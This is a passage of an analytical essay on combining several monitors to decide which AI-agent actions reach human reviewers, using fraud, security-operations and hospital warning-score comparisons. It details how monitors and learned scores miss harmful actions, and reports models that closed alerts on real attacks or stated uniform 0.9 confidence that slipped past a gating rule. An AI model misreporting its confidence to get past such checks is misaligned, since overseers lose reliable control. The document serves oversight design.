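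The number of monitors also matters. With ten yes-or-no monitors, the Chair-Varshney rule needs only 20 numbers to rank all 1,024 combinations of outputs. It needs so few because it assumes the monitors are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

Suppose half of B's false alarms fall on actions that A also flags by mistake, perhaps because both react to unusual commands, while their detections of harmful actions remain independent. A and B then both flag 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 0.002%. Leaving C aside, the likelihood ratio of the pair falls from 80 × 300 = 24,000 to 0.48 / 0.001 = 480. Weights that assume independence would put the chance of harm at 63% for an action that A and B flag but C does not, when the true figure is about 3%.

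In this case the order of the rows stays the same, so a team doing 300 reviews would lose nothing. A system that automatically blocked anything above 50% would do worse, because it would stop about 100 harmless actions a day when its designers expected two. With more overlap, the order changes too. If every false alarm from B coincides with one from A, an alarm from B without A is certain to be real and should come before cases where both fire. A team with 100 reviews a day would catch 5.3 failures using the right order and 4.4 using the order that assumes independence.

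*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair-Varshney rule to monitors whose errors are correlated. The exact version uses a correlation for every group of two or more monitors. With ten monitors, that makes 1,013 correlations for harmful actions and another 1,013 for harmless ones. Nobody could set them all by judgement, and 52 failures are too few to estimate them, so a practical model has to concentrate on the few that matter. The correlations for harmless actions, which describe how false alarms overlap, are easier to measure because nearly all of an agent's ordinary actions are harmless.

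Overlap also determines whether a second monitor is worth having. Accepting an alarm from either monitor helps when the two miss different failures, and requiring both helps when they raise false alarms on different cases (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). Recent evaluations of AI monitoring have generally found that diverse monitors together detect more than one alone, although *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found a gain only in some settings.

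### How a trained aggregator works

Training replaces the list of error rates with a fit to labelled cases. A common and simple method is logistic regression. Its inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the monitors' outputs for a past action, which can be yes-or-no alarms (1 or 0) or graded scores. The training target is 1 if people confirmed that the action was harmful and 0 if it was harmless. The output is a probability,

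*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

and training finds the weights that make the recorded labels most probable.

The sum *z* is the logarithm of the odds that the action is harmful, so logistic regression has the same form as the Chair-Varshney rule. With independent yes-or-no monitors and plenty of data, each weight approaches the difference between what that monitor's alarm adds and what its silence adds. The weights for A, B and C would be 6.0, 6.6 and 8.4. They are fairly similar, which is why counting alarms did so well in the same example.

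If A and B share false alarms, an engineer can add another input that equals 1 only when both fire, but has to think of doing so. If half of B's false alarms overlap with A's, this input's weight would be about −4.7, which would cancel most of what the second alarm would otherwise add.

Gradient-boosted trees can find such combinations without anyone specifying them in advance. A decision tree splits cases by a few conditions, such as whether A fired and whether B's score exceeds 0.7, and assigns a number to each resulting group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model's output for a case is the sum of the numbers that the trees assign to it. *An Optimized and Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction* explains that training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on trees with many groups or large numbers.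 The penalty makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns.

The model in *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, for example, can have up to 2,000 trees. Each tree is at most three conditions deep and counts at 2% of its fitted value, and training stops early if 50 further trees bring no improvement. An engineer can't read that many trees the way they would read a list of eight combinations. The study keeps logistic regression as the benchmark that more complex models have to beat.

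### How many failures training takes

*Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* (Silvey and Liu, 2024) compared several methods on 16 large medical datasets. Boosted trees had the best or joint best AUROC on 14 of them, though their average lead over logistic regression was only 0.028. Boosted trees needed a median of 9,960 cases to come within 0.02 of their full-dataset AUROC, while logistic regression needed 696 to come within 0.02 of its own.

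These totals are misleading for rare failures because the number of positive cases matters more than the total number of cases. In the dataset with the rarest outcome, which affected 2.1% of patients, logistic regression needed 2,555 cases and boosted trees needed 18,239, or about 54 and 380 patients with the outcome. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) includes a sample-size calculation in which a model with 21 parameters needed 7,027 cases when 3.14% of them were positive and 16,621 when 1.31% were, which is about 220 positive cases both times.

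Statisticians often use a rule of thumb of 10 positive cases per input. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) lists studies that recommend up to 20, and others that found 5 enough when the inputs are weakly correlated and training penalises large weights. It concludes that all such rules are too simple. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) found, in simulations based on three groups of patients, that logistic regression became stable at roughly 20 to 50 positive cases per input. More flexible methods could need over ten times as many.

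By these figures, logistic regression on ten monitors would need between 100 and 500 labelled failures, and a flexible model would probably need thousands. Anthropic had 52, but the company in the example catches about 7 failures a day, so it would have 100 labelled failures after two weeks and 2,000 after nine months, though all of them would come from cases that somebody reviewed.

It is harder to say how much a company would gain by replacing the Chair-Varshney rule with a trained model. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) notes that surveys of the field usually treat statistical and learned methods separately, which makes them difficult to compare directly.

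### Turning the score into a threshold

A score is calibrated if, among actions that score 3%, about 3% are harmful. Jarmak points out that cases arrive one at a time and the system has to decide about each as it comes. It therefore needs a threshold set in advance, and if that threshold is a probability, its reliability depends on how well the scores are calibrated. Calibration wouldn't matter if the system could wait until the end of the day and pick the top 300 cases, because that depends only on how the cases rank.

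Training data often contains a higher share of failures than real traffic does, which makes a model poorly calibrated. A model trained on 52 failures and 10,000 harmless actions would give odds of harm 52 times too high for a base rate of one in 10,000. In logistic regression, this is easy to correct by subtracting log 52, or about 3.95, from *w*₀.

Other problems are harder to fix. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a combination of signals about a language model's physics answers had the highest AUROC of the methods compared but the worst calibration. At a threshold with a 10% false positive rate, it missed 71% of the target cases, while a simpler score missed 64%.

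An engineer can also set the threshold directly from harmless cases. Gao gives the minimum as log 0.05 / log(1 − *α*) independent harmless cases for 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most *α*. For a limit of 0.3%, the rate that would use up all 300 reviews, the minimum is about 1,000 cases. Any company running agents has that many, but they have to be independent, and a hundred near-identical actions from one task provide much less information than a hundred separate tasks.

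### Spending a limited number of reviews

Ranking by probability treats all failures as equally bad. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove more generally that, with *k* reviews available, the lowest-cost policy sends people the *k* cases with the largest expected saving, leaving out any where a review costs more than it saves. For an agent's action, the saving is roughly the probability of harm times the damage a review would prevent, minus the cost of the review. A 1% chance of a deleted database may therefore deserve review before a 20% chance of a misnamed file.

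Yu and colleagues also prove that each extra review saves no more than the one before. In the example, the first 8 reviews of the day find 6.1 failures, and the other 292 find only 1.3.

Their third result is that sending cases to people raises accuracy only if people are right more often than the automatic decision on those cases. About 97% of the actions that set off B or C are harmless, so allowing all of them would be right about 97% of the time, and a reviewer who was right 95% of the time would reduce accuracy. The reviews could still be worthwhile, since a missed failure usually does much more damage than a needless block. This is a good reason to measure cost instead of accuracy, as Yu and colleagues do.

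One experiment gives reason for caution about learned scores. It used a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, and a second model trained on six groups of signals to estimate when the first would be wrong. The second model's score ranked errors slightly better than a simple rule based on the first model's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But using the score cost more, at 0.567 a day against 0.416, where 1 is the price of one review. A missed warm day cost 100 times as much as a review, so the score had to identify error risks of about 1%, and its training data contained only about 100 errors. Learned aggregators for agent failures would have to estimate even smaller probabilities.

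Some reviews may be meant to measure how often failures happen, and these should be allocated differently. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) shows that the chance of reviewing a case should be proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm, multiplied by how much the case counts towards the total. An action with a 0.01% probability of harm would get about a tenth of the chance of one at 1%, whereas a team that only wanted to catch failures would never review it. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method that learns which tasks most need checking as the labels come in. It matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in simulations, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey. To test whether an overall failure rate is above a limit, *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines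 cheap AI judgements with selected human checks. In simulations, this cost up to 39% less than using whichever of the two was cheaper on its own.

### When labelled failures are missing

Critics of learned aggregators object that good labels hardly exist. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) describes the same difficulty with physical sensors. Engineers can find a sensor's false positive rate from the background noise, but its sensitivity depends on the unknown event it is supposed to detect.

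In the three-monitor example, a company that knew the false positive rates could guess that every monitor catches half of all failures and still get the same order as in the table above. The false positive rates mostly determine the order because they differ by a factor of 100, while the sensitivities differ by a factor of less than 3. The guess would be badly wrong for a monitor that catches almost nothing. A pattern matcher that rarely fires would get a large weight even if its alarms were meaningless, and the company would need some real or realistic failures to discover the mistake.

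Another approach evaluates each monitor against the others. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* treats the combined verdict of the other detectors as the truth and counts how often each detector disagrees with it. However, *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that error rates cannot be determined from agreement alone unless the errors are independent, which is the assumption a company most needs to check.

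Agreement is more informative when combined with some human review. Suppose people have checked all the alarms, and consider only the failures that C missed. If A and B tend to catch the same failures, the number that all three monitors missed is at least the number caught only by A, times the number caught only by B, divided by the number caught by both. In the example, this minimum is 2.24 × 0.84 / 3.36 = 0.56 a day, which equals the true figure because those monitors are independent. Checking all 1,217 alarms would take four days' worth of reviews.

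Supporters of learning usually reply that a company can make its own failures. Engineers plant harmful actions in test sessions and record what each monitor reports. A few dozen are enough for a basic test of the whole system. If the system catches all *n* planted failures, then 0.05^(1/*n*) is a lower limit on its catch rate with 95% confidence. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) calculates that catching 29 out of 29 supports a rate of at least 90%, and catching 59 out of 59 supports at least 95%. Training requires more planted failures, but engineers can probably produce hundreds. However, planted failures include only the kinds somebody thought of. A flexible model may also learn to recognise an accidental feature of the test sessions, such as the file names, and then do much worse on real failures than its test results suggest.

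The other common reply is to retrain the aggregator on a schedule as new labels arrive. Recht warns that statistical rules lose accuracy quickly and take a lot of effort to keep up to date. Technology companies retrain theirs constantly, but medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades after they have stopped working well. The number of new failures also limits how much retraining can achieve. The company in the example would confirm about 52 a week, far too few to refit a large set of trees.

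## The case for a learned score inside written limits

Most of those 52 weekly failures will be of common kinds. An agent may overwrite a colleague's work every few days but try to delete the customer database once in three years, and no retraining schedule can supply enough examples of something so rare. People don't need examples to write a one-line rule that somebody must approve such a deletion. They are much worse at deciding how much a probe score of 0.6 should count when the pattern matcher finds nothing, but an aggregator can learn that from past cases. Supporters of a layered design therefore want written rules for the few decisions people are sure about and a learned score for everything else.

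This also suits a new system. A company can start with rules alone and give the score more influence as labelled failures accumulate.

### One card payment, step by step

Card issuers already work this way. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a chain of controls modelled on the one their industrial partner uses. About 0.2% of the payments in their data were fraudulent, 20 times the rate of harmful actions in the example of 100,000 agent actions.

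The chain begins with conventional security checks on the PIN, the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. Blocking rules then refuse payments that look plainly fraudulent, using only the information available at that moment. The real rules are confidential, but the researchers give a realistic example that refuses any online payment to an unsecured website. A payment that matches even one rule fails, and no person reviews the refusal, so these rules must raise very few false alarms.

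Every other payment goes through. The system then adds the customer's history, such as average spending and the location of the last purchase, and checks the payment in two ways. Scoring rules assign scores that investigators have chosen, so one might give 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. A trained model, which investigators can neither read nor edit, uses the same information to estimate the probability of fraud. A high result from either creates an alert, but investigators receive only as many alerts as they can check.

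Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a €480 phone online. The cardholder lives in Lyon, usually spends about €35 at a time and bought groceries there forty minutes earlier. The card is active and the price is within its limit. The shop has a secure website, so the blocking rule doesn't apply and the payment goes through. The shop is in Germany, so the scoring rule about continents doesn't apply either. But the amount is unusual for this customer, she has never used the shop, and two small online payments came just before, so the model puts the probability of fraud at 0.81. If investigators can check 100 payments that day and this one ranks 62nd, one of them calls the cardholder.

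She says she didn't buy a phone. The investigator labels the payment as fraud, blocks the card and checks her other recent payments. It turns out the thief made the two small ones to test the card, so one alert has produced three labelled frauds. The model retrains at the end of the day.

Small changes would have led to a different result. The payment would have failed at once on an unsecured website, whatever the model's estimate. With a shop in Brazil, the scoring rule would have created an alert even if the model had found nothing odd. At rank 140, nobody would have called, and the bank would have learned of the fraud only when the customer disputed the payment, perhaps weeks later.

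Investigators can also add a rule as soon as they notice a new kind of fraud, but retraining the model has to wait until there are enough new labels.

In some payment fraud systems, a model produces a score and rules then act on it. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes rules that use the score to determine whether the customer gets an alert, and *ARMS* (2020) describes rules that use it to accept a payment, decline it or raise an alert. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* adds that recent systems can send the riskiest cases straight to the cardholder, for example by text message, which saves investigators' time but may damage customers' trust if it happens too often.

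### What a written rule can do around a score

A rule can force escalation, so that a person looks at the case even if the learned score is low. The scoring rules in the fraud chain do this, and the hospital rule that calls for an urgent review when any single vital sign scores 3 works the same way.

A rule can instead forbid automatic approval. This is a weaker requirement, because the system may still block the case without involving a person. Claude Code's hard denies, such as the one against sending secrets to an outside address, are meant to work this way.

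A rule can also cap the number of alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model this as sending investigators the *k* riskiest payments of the day, where *k* is the number they can check. A cap on each monitor would stop one faulty monitor from filling the queue. Any cap also requires a decision about the alerts that exceed it. In the process that puts the model first, alerts that specialists have no time for are dropped or added to a backlog. For an agent, the choice would be to let the action run or keep the agent waiting.

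Finally, a rule can break ties, which are common when a score only counts alarms. One such rule puts C's alarms ahead of B's, and B's ahead of A's.

### Adding escalations and cancelling them

Some rules add cases to the reviewers' queue, while others remove them. The two have very different effects when they are wrong.

A mistaken rule that adds cases sends people harmless actions to review. They will probably notice within days and ask somebody to change the rule. A mistaken rule that cancels escalations lets failures through, and no reviewer ever sees them. The company finds out when the damage appears, or when it checks a random sample of the actions it exempted. (A rule that blocks actions outright also keeps them out of the queue, but people whose harmless work it stops will complain.)

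An added escalation can still cause a miss if reviewers have no time to spare. Suppose a company can review 300 cases a day and requires a person to review every deployment, which adds 150 harmless cases a day. That leaves 150 reviews for the cases the score ranks highest. With the three independent monitors, the number of failures caught falls from 7.4 to 6.9. Even if the rule took 290 reviews, reviewers would catch 6.2 failures with the remaining ten, because the highest-ranked cases contain most of the failures.

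A cancelling rule can do more damage. Suppose half of monitor B's false alarms come from one tool, and somebody exempts that tool from review. This frees about 99 reviews a day, which would find about 0.2 more failures if they were spent on actions that set off only A. But if the tool also accounts for 10% of failures, the exemption would miss about 0.7 failures a day. The exemption helps only if the tool accounts for less than about 3% of failures. Among 52 labelled failures, 3% is one or two cases and 10% is about five, so the company could mistake one for the other.

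### Learned scores that people can read

Another compromise is to restrict the score to a form short enough for people to read. Training chooses the details within that form, then people check the result and freeze it until somebody approves a new version.

One such form is a rule list, a short series of conditions that the system checks in order. For the three monitors, training might produce "if C fires, escalate; otherwise, if A and B both fire, escalate; otherwise, allow". This list catches 6.4 failures a day with about 12 false alarms.

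Another is an integer scorecard, in which each warning sign is worth a small whole number of points. A scorecard with 2 points for A, 3 for B and 4 for C ranks all eight combinations of alarms in the same order as the best possible score. A threshold of 4 gives the same decisions as the rule list, and a threshold of 3 gives "escalate if B or C fires".

A scorecard can lose accuracy when false alarms overlap so heavily that an alarm from B alone is more suspicious than alarms from both A and B. A scorecard that adds points for each alarm will always score both alarms higher than B alone, so it would need an extra line that subtracts points when both fire.

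A frozen set of 2,000 trees would also give the same score every time, but nobody could check it by reading it. Badriyah and colleagues did check a score that way, and they corrected its points for hypothermia.

### How Microsoft ranks security incidents

Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe a readable score that Microsoft uses for tens of thousands of customers. It ranks incidents, which are groups of related security alerts, by how urgently an analyst should look at them. The system breaks each incident into components, such as the detectors that fired, the attack technique and any critical machine involved. Each component contributes

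rarity × repetition × a multiplier set by people,

and the incident's score is the sum of these contributions.

Rarity is log((*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)), where *N* is the number of incidents in the past 30 days and *n* is the number that contain the component. With natural logarithms, a component found in one incident in 100 gets about 4.6, and one found in one in 10,000 gets about 9.2. Each repetition of a component within an incident adds less than the one before. In an incident of average length, a component counts as 1 if it appears once, 1.5 if it appears twice and 2.1 if it appears five times, and the value never exceeds 3.

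The limits people set are narrow. Security researchers can multiply a component's rarity by 0.1 to 2, and they mostly do this to give less weight to rare but unimportant signals. Another rule keeps only the three rarest components per family in each alert, because a few alerts have dozens of attack-technique labels.

A detector found in 1% of incidents adds about 9.9 points if it fires five times in an incident of average length. A match with a known threat that occurs in one incident in 10,000 adds 9.2 points if it appears once, or 0.9 if researchers have set its multiplier to 0.1. Because the score is a sum, the analyst can see which components put the incident near the top.

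Unlike a trained aggregator, this score takes its rarity values from counts of components, which need no labels. However, the researchers used expert rankings of 261 incident queues to choose how quickly the effect of repetition levels off and how much to adjust for an incident's length. The score is readable even though the system recalculates rarity every day. The system saves each version so that staff can restore an earlier one.

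To test it, security experts reviewed the full queues of 1,000 organisations without seeing any scores and picked the most urgent incidents. On average, 92.8% of the system's top ten matched the experts' top ten, compared with 52.1% for a ranking by severity. Without the multipliers and the limit on components, the formula reached 78.6%. Adding the limit alone raised this to 79.3%, and adding the multipliers alone raised it to 90.3%.

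Most of the gain over the plain formula therefore came from human judgement. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dawes's finding that people are bad at choosing weights, because the test measured agreement with experts, which experts' multipliers could be expected to improve. It didn't measure how many attacks analysts would find. The multipliers may also matter most when the data is messy. On 499 older queues, from before many customers added their own and third-party detectors, the formula reached 98.9% with the limit but no multipliers.

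Evidence from actual use is weaker. Analysts opened the details of 5.8% more incidents from the system's top ten than from a top ten ranked by severity. But they were seeing incidents in the system's order, and people tend to open what is near the top of a list. All 17 customers who answered a survey said the listed components helped them understand the scores.

### Severe alerts beside a combined score

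Freitas and colleagues put every signal into one sum. A mixed design instead lets the most serious signals raise alerts directly and combines only the weaker ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared these approaches in a simulated technology company with 200 staff, about 415,000 logged events a day and 26 types of attack.

Canale's combined score also gets its weights from counting. Each signal has a score *s*, which the system divides by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times a day that the rule behind it fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight *w* of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.20 if it fires 30 times. The system keeps a risk *r* for each person, device or program, and a new signal raises it to

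1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

If the risk starts at zero, two signals of weight 0.73 raise it to 0.93, while three of weight 0.20 raise it only to 0.49. The risk halves every six hours. An alert requires a risk of at least 0.7, and either two different signals or one with a weight of at least 0.5.

In the mixed design, alerts from severe rules about running programs skip this calculation and go straight to analysts. The table gives averages over ten simulated runs. In all four designs, the rules have exceptions for harmless activity that triggered them at the start of the run.

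| Design | Attacks found within 10 false alarms a day | Attacks found at its normal setting | False alarms a day at its normal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 52% | 60% | 62 |
| Severe rules direct, the rest combined | 56% | 67% | 30 |
| Everything combined | 63% | 63% | 11 |
| Everything combined, with risk spreading between linked people, devices and programs | 71% | 71% | 19 |

At its normal setting, the mixed design found four percentage points more attacks than combining everything, but it raised nearly three times as many false alarms. When both were limited to ten false alarms a day, the mixed design found seven points fewer. These figures favour combining everything over sending severe alerts straight to analysts, which Canale argues for. Presumably some severe rules often fire on harmless activity, and nothing in the mixed design reduces their weight.

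The gap between the two designs was smaller when Canale measured analysts' work in files, with one file for each affected person, device or program. A team that opened the ten highest-ranked files a day would find 16% of attacks with the mixed design and 21% with everything combined. With twenty files a day, it would find 34% and 32%, respectively.

Training on labelled attacks helped more. In a separate comparison on seven runs, a trained combination of the same signals found 59% of attacks within ten false alarms a day, while the counting formula found 45%. The rules in this test had no exceptions, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table.

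Direct alerts are most useful when the combined score gives too little weight to an informative signal. Canale tested a classifier that scores each program the first time it runs, in a company that installed 3,000 new harmless programs a day. The combined score, which included the classifier, found 75% of attacks that used a new malicious program, with 42 false alarms a day. Adding direct alerts raised this to 95%, with 45 false alarms. But when the harmless programs came from software-building tools missing from the classifier's training data, the combined score found only 49% of attacks, with 47 false alarms a day. Direct alerts raised this to 98%, but with 582 false alarms. A cap on direct alerts would have limited the false alarms, but the system would have missed some of the additional attacks.

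Forbidding automatic approval worked better. In Canale's complete system, which uses the design in the table's last row, Google's Gemini 4 model reads alerts and can close those it judges harmless. Three longer runs contained 209 attacks. Without Gemini, analysts received alerts for 61% of the attacks, along with 17.8 false alarms a day. When Gemini could close any alert, false alarms fell to 3.3 a day, but it closed every alert for four of the attacks. Canale then allowed it to close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk was below 0.9. This kept all four attacks in the queue but added 2.5 false alarms a day, or about three for each attack kept. Sending severe signals straight to analysts as well kept no more attacks in the queue.

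The rule isn't a guarantee. On three later runs, Gemini closed every alert about four attacks despite the rule. The simulation also contained at least 35 attacks a day. A real company of 200 people would face far fewer, so false alarms would make up much more of its analysts' work.

### Rules and a model in a coding agent

Claude Code combines written rules with a model in a similar way. Anthropic's configuration guide describes three kinds of rule that users and companies can write. A deny rule blocks matching actions, an ask rule makes Claude Code stop for the user's approval, and an allow rule lets matching actions run. The model judges most actions the rules leave undecided.

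The model's own instructions, written in plain English, include soft denies as well as the hard denies. Soft denies cover destructive actions that an exception or a direct request can permit. For example, a user can permit a deletion by asking for it specifically, but not by asking the agent to "clean up the repo".

These instructions look like override rules, but a language model interprets them, so they can't guarantee the same decision every time. A developer's personal exception can also cancel a soft deny that the company added. Anthropic tells companies to use a deny rule outside the model for anything that must never run. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, Claude Code also denies an action if the check returns no verdict, so a technical fault doesn't count as approval.

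Users write many allow rules, which exempt actions from checks. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a programming language to run any code, which is nearly equivalent. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This growth is understandable because people see each unnecessary request but rarely see what an exemption lets through. Claude Code now ignores these broad rules when the model does the checking. Narrower allow rules still apply, and Anthropic warns that they can let a destructive command run without a check. Users can turn off all allow rules for shell commands, but then every command must wait for the model.

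Anthropic has published error rates for the model, which works in two stages. The first, a quick check instructed to block when in doubt, blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real failures. The second takes longer and reviews only the actions the first blocked, so it can cancel a block but not add one. It reduced unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. On the example day of 100,000 actions, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 unnecessary blocks and miss about one more of the ten harmful actions. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

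Those tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ. The tests also measured only the model, not the allow rules that let many actions run without it.

In the study with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands. The testers refused just six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. This supports saving people's attention for a few cases, although real failures are often less obvious than these commands.

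### Whether the layers inherit both kinds of fault

Critics object that a layered design has the faults of both methods. Experts can still write bad rules, and the score still needs labelled failures and can still drift. Somebody also has to maintain both parts and remove rules that no longer help. *ARMS* automates this removal in fraud detection.

The layers can also interfere with each other. In the fraud chain, payments refused by a blocking rule never enter the database of authorised payments that supplies the model's training data. If investigators later remove the rule, the model may have no recent examples of the fraud that the rule used to stop. Conversely, retraining the model can disrupt a rule that escalates everything scored above 0.9, because a score of 0.9 from the new model may not mean what it did before.

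Canale found an extreme case of this when replacing Gemini with small models trained for the task. The small models gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so the rule requiring at least 0.9 never stopped them. One of them closed every alert for 15 of the 25 attacks whose outcome depended on its decisions.

Supporters reply that the faults don't simply add together. Suppose a score misses 17% of failures, and a few rules that force escalation catch a third of the missed ones. The miss rate falls to about 11%, and mistakes in the rules only add reviewing time. Even in Canale's extreme case, 102 other attacks reached analysts whatever the small model decided, because they had triggered a severe rule or had a risk of at least 0.9.

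This reply is convincing for a short list of rules that add escalations, as long as reviewers have time for the extra cases. It is less convincing for exemptions, because a mistaken exemption keeps reviewers from seeing failures that the score would have caught. A company could reasonably let any engineer add an escalation rule, subject to a cap, but require a second person's approval and an end date for every exemption.

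## How many failures each design catches for the same reviewing effort

A company that can review 300 cases a day could choose them with a points rule, a trained score, or a trained score with override rules. The relevant comparison is how many failures each design would find in its 300 reviews.

Accuracy figures have to be converted before they answer this. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, finding one failure takes on average

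1 + (*f* / *s*) × (1 − *b*) / *b* reviews.

*Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI* cites a hospital study in which NEWS2, at its usual threshold of 5 points, had a sensitivity of 72% and a false positive rate of 14%. Staff had to evaluate 8.2 patients for each one who died, had a cardiac arrest or needed unplanned critical care within a day. If a monitor had the same sensitivity and false positive rate on a day with 10 harmful actions among 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 1,900 flagged actions for each harmful one.

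When failures are this rare, the reviewing effort is almost proportional to *f* / *s*. A design that halves the false alarms and catches just as many failures therefore nearly halves the effort, whatever the exact base rate. This means hospital studies can suggest how much effort one design saves relative to another, but their absolute numbers don't apply to agents.

### Six warning scores in seven hospitals

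*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 patient stays at seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States. eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index are commercial scores that their makers had fitted to patient data. The other three, NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score, are points scores. The patient deteriorated in 16,693 stays (4.6%), which meant moving from a ward to intensive care or dying on the ward.

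eCART, which uses gradient-boosted trees, had an AUROC of 0.895. NEWS2 had 0.831, NEWS 0.829, the Rothman Index 0.828, the Epic index 0.808 and the Modified Early Warning Score 0.757.

To compare workloads, the researchers set the NEWS threshold at 5 and gave every other score the threshold that came closest to matching NEWS's sensitivity. The last column of the table is the second column divided by the third.

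| Score | Patients alerted on | Deteriorations found | Patients per deterioration found |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (trained) | 73,761 | 13,989 | 5.3 |
| Rothman Index (trained) | 76,287 | 11,805 | 6.5 |
| NEWS2 (points) | 107,208 | 13,719 | 7.8 |
| NEWS (points) | 115,301 | 14,055 | 8.2 |
| Epic Deterioration Index (trained) | 121,471 | 13,685 | 8.9 |
| Modified Early Warning Score (points) | 131,572 | 13,792 | 9.5 |

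eCART alerted on 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and found 66 fewer deteriorations. A hospital that switched would save about 630 patient reviews for each deterioration it gave up. By lowering eCART's threshold slightly, it could presumably find those 66 as well and still keep most of the saving.

The Epic index is also a trained score, but it alerted on 6,170 more patients than NEWS and detected 370 fewer deteriorations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for the index over 542,983 stays, though about two-thirds of them come from Edelson and colleagues' study. Two earlier studies, which defined deterioration differently, found that the Epic index outperformed NEWS. Still, a hospital can't assume that a score will save work just because it was trained.

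The ratio in the last column can mislead when scores find different numbers of deteriorations. At a stricter threshold, based on a NEWS of 7, eCART and the Rothman Index both alerted on 3.7 patients per deterioration found, but eCART found 12,711 deteriorations and the Rothman Index only 7,927. Any score can achieve a good ratio by flagging only the most obvious cases, so a fair comparison has to hold constant either the number of patients reviewed or the number of deteriorations found. At the same threshold, eCART found 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and alerted on 4,809 fewer patients.

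There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, and both Edelson and Churpek reported a patent on eCART that pays royalties. The researchers calculated eCART and the points scores afterwards, whereas staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores at the time. If a visible score led to treatment that prevented a deterioration, that useful alert would have counted as a false one.

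The study also counted a deterioration as found if the score had crossed the threshold at any earlier point in the stay. With a NEWS threshold of 5, the median warning came 31 hours before the deterioration, compared with 22 hours for eCART, and a quarter of the NEWS warnings came more than 110 hours before. Some of those earliest warnings probably had little to do with the deterioration.

It is also unclear how much of eCART's advantage comes from learning to combine signals. It has 97 inputs, including laboratory results and trends. Two of the most important, the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure in the past 24 hours, don't appear in any of the other five scores, but people could write a points rule that used them. The equivalent for AI agents might be a rule that uses some of the session's history instead of only the latest action, which would need no training.

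### Newer comparisons

eCART's developers have since tested it more widely. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, used 1.77 million past admissions to 21 hospitals. At similar sensitivities of about 50%, 9.0% of eCART's alerts were correct and 5.4% of those from NEWS. That is about 11 alerts per correct one, compared with 18 or 19. When eCART ran live on another 205,946 admissions, its AUROC barely changed, at 0.828. But its training data included more than 32,000 transfers to intensive care, far more failures than a company running agents is likely to have.

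A hospital in Wigan, England, had far fewer cases to learn from, with about 2,000 deteriorations in its training data. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports that logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees all did worse there than NEWS2. A survival model, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time, did better. It used NEWS2 as one of its inputs, so the learned score was built on the written one.

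In the study's headline result, 60% of the new model's most serious alerts were correct, compared with 16% for NEWS2 at 7 or more. But those alerts caught only 14% of deteriorations, while NEWS2 caught 38%. Results from a longer test period allow a fairer comparison. When both caught about a third of deteriorations, 14% of the model's alerts and 11% of NEWS2's were correct. When both caught about 17 or 18%, 29% of the model's alerts and 18% of NEWS2's were correct. The model therefore needed about a fifth fewer alerts than NEWS2 in the first case and nearly two-fifths fewer in the second.

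The most sceptical evidence comes from Denmark. *Complex models, marginal benefits* used 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals to predict death within 24 hours. A boosted-tree model with laboratory results and medical histories had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.902 for NEWS. The researchers then calculated the net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the correct predictions:

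net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × *p* / (1 − *p*)) / number of patients,

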